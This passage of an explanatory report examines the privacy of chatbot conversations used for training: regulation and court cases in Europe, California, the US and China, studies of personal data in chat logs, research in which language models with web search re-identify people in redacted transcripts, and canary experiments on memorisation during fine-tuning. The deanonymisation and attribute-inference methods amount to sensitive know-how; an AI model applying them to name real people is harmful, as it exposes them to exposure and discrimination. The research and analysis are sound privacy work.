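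The new exception for health and similar data could matter more for chats, since the existing ban on using such data is the harder obstacle. According to Cornelißen, the Council would allow such data in training sets if it got there incidentally. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. It is debatable whether health data is "incidental" in a service that people regularly ask about their health.

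The Council kept the definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, but added a rule that pseudonymised data is not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. If a developer sold transcripts about "Patient A" to another company, the GDPR might not apply to the buyer. An annotation firm working on the developer's behalf would still be covered.

### Enforcement in Europe

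Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, acted first. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data breach, it temporarily banned OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban on condition that OpenAI make a list of changes. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had not shown that it identified a legal ground for training before it started. The other violations concerned transparency, age checks and the failure to report the breach.

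The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the decision on jurisdictional grounds on 18 March 2026. When a company has its EU base in one country, that country's regulator leads on cross-border cases. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then. But the court relied on EDPB guidance that a pending case moves to the lead regulator if the company sets up in the EU before a final decision. That guidance describes the issue as arising "mainly" with continuing violations, and the court took "mainly" to mean that it could arise with completed ones too.

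The court never examined whether OpenAI had a legal ground for training, so the ruling doesn't show that the company's practices were lawful. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for the period of ChatGPT's launch. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European regulator had issued a final decision on that period by March 2026. By contrast, South Korea fined the developer of the chatbot Lee Luda in 2021 for misusing private messages.

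The temporary ban had more effect than the fine. Within weeks, it led OpenAI to publish a privacy notice, introduce age checks and, in April 2023, add the setting that lets users opt out of training.

Ireland's regulator has mostly relied on pressure. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause its plan to train on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, de-identification and filters on the model's output. The resumed programme also covered people's conversations with Meta AI. A German consumer organisation tried to stop the use of public posts, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused an injunction on 23 May 2025 and accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The court also read the ban on sensitive data narrowly, and thought that for people mentioned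 in somebody else's post it would take effect only once they asked Meta to remove the data. On that reading, the ban would not protect people who, like Joan Petrie, don't know there is anything to remove.

In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the country's High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. The case ended in September, when X agreed never to use the disputed data, which it had collected between May and August. The regulator opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

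These cases mainly concerned public posts, which people expect strangers to read. No European court has yet ruled on whether legitimate interest can justify training on private chatbot conversations by default.

### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California's Consumer Privacy Act requires companies to tell people why they collect data and to limit its use to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. It gives people no general right to keep their chats out of training. Residents can opt out of the sale of their data, but a company that trains its own model on its users' chats isn't selling those chats. Residents can also limit some uses of sensitive data, but only where the company tries to infer characteristics about them.

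The right to deletion covers only data that a company collected from the person who asks. The nurse supplied Joan Petrie's details, so Petrie could not use this right even if she lived in California.

California has legislated on the question that divided Hamburg and the EDPB. Since January 2025, its privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Another state law, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data and to disclose whether it includes personal information.

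The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has several times made companies delete models as well as the data used to build them. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition models built on users' photos after misleading people about its use of the technology. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built on children's data from a diet app.

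The case most relevant to chatbots is probably the one over Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's voice recordings for too long and failed to honour deletion requests. The order barred Amazon from creating or improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided how far the FTC's power to demand deletion extends, and none of them involved a large language model.

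In February 2024, FTC staff warned that it could be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training and disclose this only through a retroactive amendment to its privacy policy. The warning was a blog post and created no new rule, but it applied an existing one. The FTC had brought a case over a retroactive policy change as early as 2004. Anthropic's 2025 switch to training by default looks fairly safe by this standard, because the company announced it and made existing users choose.

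### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law has no equivalent of legitimate interest, so a company that wants to train on personal data usually needs consent. For sensitive data it needs separate consent, which people give for that specific use rather than as part of a general agreement. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI repeat the consent requirement for training data. They also prohibit providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and from unlawfully keeping inputs that could identify a user.

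Under technical guidance from 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, providers should let users turn off training on what they type. The setting should be easy to reach, for instance within four clicks of the main screen. An opt-out is hard to reconcile with a law based on consent, because it implies that training is on until the user turns it off. Providers presumably treat acceptance of their terms as consent and the opt-out as a way to withdraw it.

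In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published stricter draft rules for human-like chatbots, such as virtual companions. Under the draft, a provider could not train on users' conversations or sensitive data without separate consent, unless another law allowed it. For minors, a guardian would have to consent. It makes sense to start with companions because people tend to confide in them, although people also tell general-purpose chatbots a great deal.

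### A court order against deletion

Privacy law can give people a right to have their chats deleted, but a court can still order a company to keep them. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles without permission. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the chatbot reproduced its journalism, and it worried that users who had used ChatGPT to get around its paywall would delete their chats.

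On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs that users had asked it to delete or that privacy law required it to delete. The order covered consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

The newspaper and other publishers also wanted to search the chats that OpenAI still had. After negotiating over larger numbers, OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. It later proposed to run the searches itself and hand over only the relevant results, arguing that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January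 2026. He thought that de-identification and a confidentiality order protected users well enough, and noted that they had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

That last argument holds for the nurse but not for the patient. If the letter were in the sample, de-identification would probably remove Joan Petrie's name and number, but the lawyers might still read about an epileptic sawmill worker in Harlow Bend. Deleting the chat would have protected her only if the nurse had done it early enough. A chat deleted in January 2025 was normally gone by the time of the preservation order, but OpenAI had to keep one deleted that June.

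## What real conversations reveal about the people in them

A company that de-identifies its chats, as OpenAI had to do with the 20 million it gave the newspapers, leaves most of the text in place. How much that text reveals depends on what people tell chatbots and on how easily someone can match the details to a person. Companies rarely let outsiders read their users' chats, so researchers work mostly with public collections or with chat histories that users download and donate. WildChat, one of the public collections, came from people who agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models.

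### Identifiers and sensitive topics in WildChat

For *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample of 5,000 English conversations from WildChat. They took only one from each internet address, so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate, and left out very short requests and those with identical openings. They ran Microsoft's commercial tool for detecting identifiers over the text and had GPT-4 label each conversation by task, such as translation or story writing, and by sensitive topic, such as health or sex. When they checked 20 conversations for each label, GPT-4 was right nearly nine times out of ten on average. They checked only labels that GPT-4 had applied, so the result doesn't show how many sensitive conversations it missed.

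The detector found at least one identifier in over 70% of the conversations. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that the usual types of identifier don't cover, such as sexual preferences or drug use. The researchers were struck by how often identifiers turned up in tasks that sound impersonal: 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests contained one. Both figures are below the overall rate, so these tasks aren't unusually risky, but the figures do show that people paste in whole documents without removing identifiers. One user pasted in a work message about a negotiated price, with the names of the people involved.

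The 70% figure is the share of conversations in which the detector flagged something, which is not the same as the share that could expose somebody. Most of what it found was names of people and organisations, and a company's name often reveals nothing about anyone. Many of the people named are fictional, because WildChat users ask for a lot of fiction. The detector also made systematic mistakes. It mistook computer code for web addresses, and none of the strings it flagged as international bank account numbers were account numbers. Most were access tokens for services such as Telegram, which their owners would still want to keep secret. The researchers dropped several categories because of high error rates, including passport numbers, although one flagged passport number was real.

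Other problems lower the figure. WildChat's makers had already run a redaction tool over the collection. The tool often missed badly formatted identifiers but presumably caught many others, so the original chats must have contained more identifiers. Identifier detectors would also miss most of the sensitive topics. For example, revealing an erotic story with invented names could embarrass its author far more than revealing their employer's name.

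It is also hard to know how closely WildChat's users resemble other people. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some chose the service to hide what they were doing from OpenAI, which would explain the amount of erotica and the many attempts to get around the models' rules. Others may have held back because they had agreed to share their chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that the researchers told WildChat's makers what they had found, and that the makers took steps to remove more personal details. Anyone who had already downloaded the collection would still have the earlier version.

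Fiction also makes disclosure harder to measure. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) used software to extract personal facts from WildChat and a similar collection, and instructed it to accept only facts about the user so that it wouldn't attribute a character's sex life to the person writing the story. This rule is sensible, but it would also skip Joan Petrie, the patient in the nurse's letter, who is real but isn't the user.

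### Donated chat histories

Donated histories are closer to ordinary use, because people wrote most of the messages before they knew researchers would read them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR and hand them over. GPT-4o then checked each turn (one user message and its reply) for personal data the user had disclosed, and found some in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns.

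That is half the WildChat rate, even though these conversations were much longer. The rate is probably lower because GPT-4o had to judge whether a message disclosed something about a person, whereas the WildChat detector flagged any name. GPT-4o's judgements were fairly rough, matching human labels 79% of the time on a test set of 262 turns.

Disclosure depended heavily on what people were doing. Personal data appeared in 51% of conversations about health, and in more than half of those about mental health, job applications and drafting emails. People can't easily get help with a job application without describing their career. They disclosed something in more than 35% of turns when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with about 20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. Locations were the most common type of personal data, and information about family and friends was almost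 as common, so much of this data concerns people who, like Joan Petrie, never used the chatbot.

Karnam and colleagues also found that the share of participants who disclosed something personal rose from between 60% and 70% early on to over 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They suggest the increase happened because people came to trust the system more. Heavier use could explain some of it, since someone who sends more messages has more chances to mention something personal.

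Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected a larger set of ChatGPT histories from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. Using an open Llama model, they found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. The typical user had disclosed personal information within the first 14% of their history.

Of the messages with personal information, the model classed 25% as being about work or education, 19% about lifestyle and habits, and 12% about mood or personality. It classed only 2% as personal identifiers and 2% as account credentials such as passwords. These figures understate how often identifiers occur, because a message about someone's job may also contain a name. Even so, a tool that removed every identifier would leave something personal in most of these messages.

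| Conversations | What counted | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 from WildChat, in English | Any identifier the detector flagged, including names of organisations | Over 70% of conversations |
| About 135,000 donated by 300 people in the US and Europe | Personal data as the GDPR defines it, according to GPT-4o | 35% of conversations, 22% of turns |
| 1.24 million messages donated in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan | Twenty types of personal information, according to a Llama model | 34.5% of messages |

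Donors aren't typical users either. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and paid them $5. People with something serious to hide probably declined. The three studies use different definitions and imperfect labels, so none gives a reliable rate for ChatGPT users in general. But they all found personal information to be common, and a developer that trains on millions of chats should expect a lot of it in the data.

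### How ordinary details lead to a name

Suppose a company has removed Joan Petrie's name and phone number from the nurse's letter. The text still mentions Harlow Bend, the sawmill and epilepsy. If 40 of the town's 900 people work at the sawmill, the first two details leave 40 candidates. If one person in a hundred has epilepsy, the chance that none of her 39 colleagues has it is

$$0.99^{39} \approx 0.68$$

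The chance that she is the only person who fits is therefore about two in three. The letter also uses the pronoun "she". If only ten of the 40 workers are women, the chance that no other woman there has epilepsy is $0.99^{9}$, or about 91%. Each detail is fairly harmless by itself, and few people would think of a pronoun as personal data.

A neighbour could supply the name from memory. A stranger would need linkage, which means matching the text to another source about the same person, such as a staff list or a story in the local paper. If the company had also deleted the town's name, the stranger might start with attribute inference, which means working out facts the text doesn't state. For example, a remark that the patient takes the Tuesday ferry to the clinic could suggest a town. Skilled investigators have always been able to do this, but it took them hours per person, and language models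 can do both steps with much less time and effort.

### Inferring facts that nobody stated

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a Reddit user who complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make in Melbourne. GPT-4 correctly concluded that the user lived there. The researchers tested nine models on the public comments of 520 Reddit users, asking for eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They had worked out the answers themselves by reading the comments, sometimes using a search engine.

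The best model got about 85% of the attributes right on its first guess and 95% within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast. The models could still infer many attributes, including age and location, from comments that had been through anonymisation software, because the software left in regional slang and other indirect clues.

Staab and colleagues chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details such as income, and they included an attribute in the test only if a human reader had managed to infer it. The 85% result therefore shows that models are nearly as good as careful human readers when the clues are there. It does not show that a model can work out most people's income from their comments.

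Zaman and Garimella ran a similar test on real chats. They took the histories of 1,057 donors, removed every message that their Llama model had flagged as disclosing something about the user, and had the same model infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when the model misses members of a group or puts the wrong people in it.

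| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Simpler statistical model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The score for country is less impressive than it looks, because someone who writes to ChatGPT in Portuguese is probably not from India, Nigeria or Pakistan. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names from the remaining messages. On age, the Llama model did hardly better than the simpler one.

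The mistakes followed a pattern. The model took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that they were American. It identified only half of the women as women and placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain. It got the age bracket wrong for all 59 people aged 45 or over. For people who don't fit the stereotypes, being identified is less of a danger than being mistaken for a different kind of person, for example when a company chooses which adverts to show them.

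Zaman and Garimella could compare the chats of 212 of the Indian donors with the same people's Google and YouTube histories. The chats predicted age, education and voting preference better, while the search histories predicted religion, income and gender better, so by this measure a chat history is about as revealing as a search history.

Country, gender and age still leave millions of candidates, and a diagnosis would reduce that number much faster. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could infer health information, using invented conversations to avoid exposing real patients. One model played a user with a profile from a US health survey and was instructed to keep personal information private by default, while another played the chatbot. A separate model then read the conversation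 and could recover 33% to 41% of the profile's 21 attributes. When it inferred an attribute, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time.

All but one of the 240 conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about the user's mental health, as expected in conversations on that subject. It is unclear how well the simulated users represent real ones, because the model had access to the complete profile while it wrote and may have revealed things that a person wouldn't. However, Wang and colleagues found that the amount of disclosure was similar to that in real counselling transcripts.

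### Finding a known person's chat

Sometimes the attacker already knows the name and wants to learn more about the person. A colleague of Joan Petrie's might know that she works at the sawmill, has been off sick and recently saw a specialist. If the colleague could search a collection of redacted chats, those facts might lead to the letter, which would reveal her diagnosis.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of linkage on WildChat in *A False Sense of Privacy*. They summarised each conversation and had a language model split the summary into single facts. For each conversation, they gave a simulated attacker three of these facts, chosen at random and reworded. A search tool looked for each fact in the collection, and the attacker picked the conversation that matched most often. The attacker found the right conversation 97% of the time before redaction and 82% of the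 time after Microsoft's detector had masked the identifiers. The success rate fell further when a language model rewrote the text.

Xin and colleagues also measured how much of the original content the attacker could recover from the conversation they had picked. They report that 74% of the information was still available after redaction, compared with 85% without it. The unredacted figure was below 100% because the search sometimes picked the wrong conversation and the scoring was imperfect. The difference of 11 percentage points is small, but it describes the effect of redaction more fairly than the 74% figure alone.

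The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The three facts came from the conversation itself, so they were bound to be relevant, and the conversation was certain to be in the collection. Joan Petrie's colleague wouldn't know whether anyone had ever pasted a letter about her into a chatbot, and most of what the colleague knows about her wouldn't be in the letter.

### Naming strangers

The best-known test on published transcripts is *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026). It used data from 1,250 interviews, released by Anthropic on 4 December 2025, in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li looked at the 125 interviews with scientists, found 24 that mentioned published work, and had a language model with web search look for the publications. The model found six. Some were theses, which have only one author,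 so they identified the speaker. Others narrowed the possibilities to a list of co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the participants in 33 of the scientists' interviews. Their system named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They accepted a name only if at least three out of four runs produced it. This filters out random guesses, but a system can repeat a wrong name, and only Anthropic could confirm who the participants were.

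How alarming these results look depends heavily on the denominator. Li succeeded with 25% of the interviews that mentioned a publication, but with only 5% of all the scientists. For Lermen and colleagues, the figures are 27% and 7%. The higher figures are a fair guide to the risk for someone who describes distinctive work that anyone can find online.

These were also interviews rather than ordinary chats, and the interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent project from start to finish. A user who wants help with a spreadsheet has no reason to do that. But people regularly paste in unfinished papers and reports, which may describe a project in more detail than an interview would.

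Li told Anthropic about the results the day after the release and suggested taking the data down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The answer is reasonable on consent, but it fits badly with the interviewer's assurance to people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Identification could do harm, because some of the scientists criticised colleagues and others described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow.

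To find out how often such attacks succeed, researchers need people whose identity they already know. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave a summary of each person's posts to a model with web search. The model named 67% of the users correctly, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

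Wen and Li had a model write an invented interview for each of 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, using facts from the person's website and other linked pages. They then removed direct identifiers. The best systems named 47% to 48% of these people. Three models named between 15% and 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. A company therefore can't prevent this kind of attack just by cutting off a model's internet access.

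They also measured the effect of masking names, organisations and places with a standard redaction tool. On a sample of 143 interviews in which at least one system had already identified the person, masking lowered the average success rate from 75% to 62%. After masking, at least one of the 12 systems could still identify the person in 85% of the interviews. The tool had changed less than half a percent of the text. It would not mask a phrase that combined an ordinary job title with an unusual project and the years someone spent on it, although that combination may fit only one person.

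### What makes identification harder

Attackers can name a stranger only if the details in the text also appear somewhere else next to a name. In Wen and Li's test, the systems confidently and correctly named 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors. A professor's publications are online and describe work that few other people do, whereas an actor shares each film with a large cast. Everyone in the test had a public website or something similar, and the Hacker News users had published their own identities, so both experiments probably overstate the risk for most people. A stranger would find it much harder to identify a sawmill worker with no online profile, and the greater risk to Joan Petrie comes from people who already know her.

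More text also makes a person easier to identify. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them up again. When the system was set so that 90% of its proposed matches were correct, it found 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48% of those with ten or more films in common. This is a good reason for a developer to unlink chats from accounts, since a single conversation offers far fewer clues than three years of conversations under the same user number.

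Having many more candidates to search through makes people only somewhat harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, again with the system set so that 90% of the matches it made were correct. It found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. They estimate that it would find about 45% among a million, though nobody has tested this.

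Attackers have a bigger problem when they don't know whether the person is on the list at all. Let $m$ be the share of people in the transcripts who also appear among the candidates. For those people, the system gives the right name with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $w$. For everyone else, it should stay silent but gives a wrong name with probability $f$. The share of its answers that are right is then

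$$\text{precision} = \frac{m t}{m t + m w + (1-m) f}$$

If a system has $t$ = 50%, $w$ = 2% and $f$ = 1%, and everyone in the transcripts is on the list, 96% of the names it gives are right. If only one person in a hundred is on the list, only 33% are. An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident matches, but will then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could still find about 9% of the people on the list, with 90% of its answers right, even if only one person in 10,000 was on it. That estimate comes from matching older and newer comments by the same Reddit users, which is probably easier than matching a chat to a public profile.

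All these attacks also require access to the text. WildChat and the Anthropic interviews are public, so anyone can download them and try the attacks as often as they like. A developer normally keeps its training set private, and can limit who searches it and log their searches. Outsiders can only query the finished model, which may have retained little or nothing of any particular letter.

Li points out that more of the scientists may become identifiable as they publish the projects they described, and that later models will probably be better at finding them. A developer that keeps transcripts private can reduce this risk by deleting old ones. Anthropic could take down the interviews it published, but other people would still have their copies.

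## Experiments on what a model keeps from conversations it is trained on

An outsider without access to the stored transcripts can still query a model trained on them. What the model can reveal depends on what it retained from training, and nobody can tell that by inspecting its weights. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they choose the training data, train a model and test what it can reproduce.

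### Planted secrets

Canaries, which are random secrets planted in the training data, make better test material than real details, because a model may guess real details without having learned them. If the canary is the code 2893 for a fictitious Noel Adler, the researcher prompts the trained model with everything except the code. A model that has learned nothing about the code has one chance in 10,000 of guessing it.

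Training can also make the right code more likely without making it the model's first choice. Exposure captures this. If there are $N$ candidates and the model ranks the true code at $r$, its exposure in bits is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

For a four-digit code, rank 1 of 10,000 gives the maximum exposure of 13.29 bits, and rank 100 gives half that, 6.64 bits. If the model has memorised nothing about the code, the true code is equally likely to be in either half of the ranking, so the median exposure by chance is about 1 bit rather than zero.

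Exposure measures how highly the model ranks the code among the candidates, not how likely the model is to output it. A code can rank first and still not appear in the model's answer, so researchers usually also let the model write an answer and check whether it contains the code.

### What fine-tuning asks the model to predict

In supervised fine-tuning, developers usually mask the user's message. If $x$ is everything that comes before the reply and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ are the tokens of the reply, training tries to minimise the loss

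$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum includes only the reply's tokens, but the user's words affect the probability of each of those tokens, and so they affect how training changes the weights.

Suppose Joan Petrie's phone number appears in both the nurse's message and the assistant's tidier letter. A model that is good at copying will already give each digit in the letter a probability close to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so training has almost no error to correct. If the number is missing from the message, the model has to guess each digit from ten options, which adds about 2.3 per digit to the loss. Training can reduce that loss only by associating the digits with something else in the conversation, such as her name.

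Loss masking should give good protection to details that appear only in the user's message. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, found it highly effective at keeping a model from memorising chosen passages. Against deliberate attacks, masking made users' queries infeasible to recover in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), but only reduced the risk in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026).

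Developers don't always mask users' messages from the training loss. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes doing so for the Polish model Bielik. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) tried both ways and kept the loss on the prompts because the average score was slightly higher (39.4 against 38.7). In TRL, a widely used training library, developers who want to train only on the assistant's messages in a set of conversations have to switch that option on, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, so someone could easily train on users' words without having decided to.

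### Secrets the model can copy

Avi Schwarzschild, Om Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI tested the effect of copying in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, published in October 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' queries by topic. They mixed 64 canaries into about 10,000 training examples, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code. The reply always contained the code. In some runs the customer's query also contained the code, so the model could copy it, and in others the word "redacted" replaced the code in the query. At test time the researchers hid the code and measured how highly the model ranked it.

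When the code had been visible in the query, the median exposure stayed below 1.2, about the level expected by chance, even after 64 appearances. When the query had been redacted, the median reached the ceiling of 13.29 by 16 appearances. The model trained on visible codes had evidently learned only to copy them. When the researchers put a different code in the query, the model repeated the new one every time.

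The researchers found the same contrast with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, which had to type a longer code of letters and digits. After 128 appearances with the code visible on screen, median exposure was 1.39. With the code blacked out, four appearances were enough to reach the maximum. The maximum was 14.29 because they ranked each code among 20,000 candidates.

In one test, the screenshot showed a scrambled code that the model had to unscramble, and exposure fell in between. Reversing blocks of characters hardly raised exposure above the level for plain copying. Shifting each character four places along the alphabet raised it to 3.05, and combining this shift with a reversal of eight characters raised it to 8.76. The model seems to rely more on memory when the reply is harder to work out from the conversation.

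This result is reassuring for many ordinary chats, where the assistant repeats what the user has just typed. But the secrets were invented codes, and the researchers did not try hostile prompts that might extract more of them. They warn against treating the low figures as a privacy guarantee and doubt that facts about a person would behave exactly like codes. The result also applies only to masked fine-tuning. If a developer uses chats for further pretraining, as Meta appears to have done, the model also has to predict the nurse's message, including the first mention of the phone number, which it cannot copy from earlier in the chat. It is unclear how the result applies to reinforcement learning.

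### How partial redaction could backfire

These results suggest that redaction could sometimes make memorisation worse, though nobody seems to have tested this on real chats. Suppose a tool removes Joan Petrie's phone number from the nurse's message but misses it in the assistant's letter. The training example then has the same form as the redacted canaries, with a gap in the input and the true number in the reply. The model can't copy the number from the input, so training pushes it to associate the number with her name. If the tool had missed both copies, the model would probably have memorised less.

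A mismatch like this could arise in several ways. A developer might redact only users' messages, assuming that personal data comes from users. The assistant might reformat a number, and the tool might then recognise only one version. Or the developer might cut a long chat into pieces, leaving the user's mention of the number in one piece and the assistant's in the next.

A real phone number may appear only once in the training data, and the bank canaries had to be repeated to reach the exposure ceiling. But a model can retain some information from a single appearance. In the screenshot experiment, codes that appeared once with the source blacked out had a median exposure of 4.11, compared with about 1 by chance.

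The opposite mistake, removing the number from the reply but leaving it in the nurse's message, is less serious for memorisation because masked training never trains the model to produce the number. A human reviewer could still read it, though. Developers could avoid most mismatches by searching the whole conversation for each identifier the tool finds and replacing every occurrence with the same stand-in.

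### Repetition, timing and other secrets

Repeating the codes more often increased memorisation when they were missing from the input. In a simpler experiment, where the small model Qwen3-1.7B learned to rewrite rough emails, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of about 4. At 16 appearances, exposure reached the maximum and the model could often write out the code.

When a canary appears in training can matter just as much as how often it appears. For the bank queries, the researchers placed all eight appearances of each canary in the first, middle or last fifth of training. They also used two schedules for the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. One kept the rate constant and the other, cosine decay, gradually reduced it. The table shows median exposure in bits.

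| Where the canary appeared | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

When the learning rate was constant, later examples left the strongest traces, presumably because the model had less time to forget them. The last examples left almost no trace when the rate fell during training, because the steps had become so small. Mireshghallah and Li gave the fact that fine-tuning comes after pretraining as one reason to worry about it more. Within a single run, later examples seem to leave stronger traces only if the learning rate stays high.

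How strongly the model memorised a canary also depended on the other canaries in the data. When every canary in a run appeared four times, the bank model's median exposure was 3.36. When some of the others appeared more often, canaries that appeared only four times reached the ceiling. The researchers don't explain this. The frequently repeated canaries may teach the model to recall a code from a name in general, which would make the rarer ones easier to learn. If so, one person's privacy risk depends partly on what is in other people's chats.

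This makes a clean result from a company's canary test hard to interpret. If the company planted canaries in users' messages and had the assistant repeat them, the test may show only that the model can copy them. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing each secret when it is visible, when it is hidden, and when it is replaced by another, and varying its position in the training data.

### Names that appear only in the input

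Every canary in the OpenAI study appeared in the assistant's reply. A chat can also contain names that the assistant never repeats, and Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. In their main experiment, which used 26,306 German discharge letters, a model was trained to read a letter and write the follow-up plan. The researchers masked any names in the plans, so names appeared only in the input.

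To test what the model remembered, the researchers gave it the 50 tokens before a name in one of the letters and checked whether it continued with the name. In an easier version, they also gave it the name's first letter. They concluded that fine-tuning can make a model memorise names it never had to produce, which seems to contradict the OpenAI result.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. In the strict version of the test, the small model Llama 3.2 1B got one name right before fine-tuning and between zero and two afterwards, depending on the run. When the model was given the first letter, the average number of correct answers rose from 25 to 46, but the number of different names among them barely changed, from 15 to 14. The larger 8-billion-parameter Llama model did worse after fine-tuning than before.

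The dramatic numbers come from a measure the researchers call cross-memorisation, which counts any name the model writes that occurs anywhere in the dataset, even if it belongs to a different patient. By this measure, the untuned 1B model already scored 1,940. When the researchers told it that it was recovering text from its training data, it produced 17,282 different names that appear in the hospital's letters. The letters are private and the model had never seen them, so it must have been guessing common names. The fine-tuned model produced 17,725 under the same prompt.

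Some of the other models did score much higher after fine-tuning. The count for the 3-billion-parameter Llama rose from 945 to 4,803, for example, but the count for a Gemma model of similar size fell from 1,234 to 499. Five runs of the 1B model that differed only in their random starting point scored from 376 to 2,925, so differences of this size may be largely due to chance.

Szep and colleagues also report that the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. They take this as evidence that repetition is a poor predictor of memorisation, but their cross-memorisation measure also counts lucky guesses, and that much noise would make any effect of repetition hard to detect. Names in the letters' headings were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only at a learning rate ten times higher, so position and context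 evidently matter as well as frequency.

The comparison with OpenAI is harder still for two reasons. The researchers trained the models on the data 10 to 25 times over, which gave the models many chances to memorise it, and the paper doesn't state whether the loss covered the letters or only the plans. The Hugging Face training tool they used can do either, depending on the settings and the data format. If the loss covered the letters, the models were trained to predict the names directly, and we can learn little from the experiment about masked chats.

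The two papers therefore conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. The Munich group showed that the fine-tuned model gave higher probabilities to the names in the letters, but a model trained on thousands of German medical letters will get better at predicting names in such letters generally. A comparison with names from letters outside the training set would have helped to separate this general improvement from memorisation. A model may still retain something from masked text, but this study doesn't establish that it does.

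### Correct guesses

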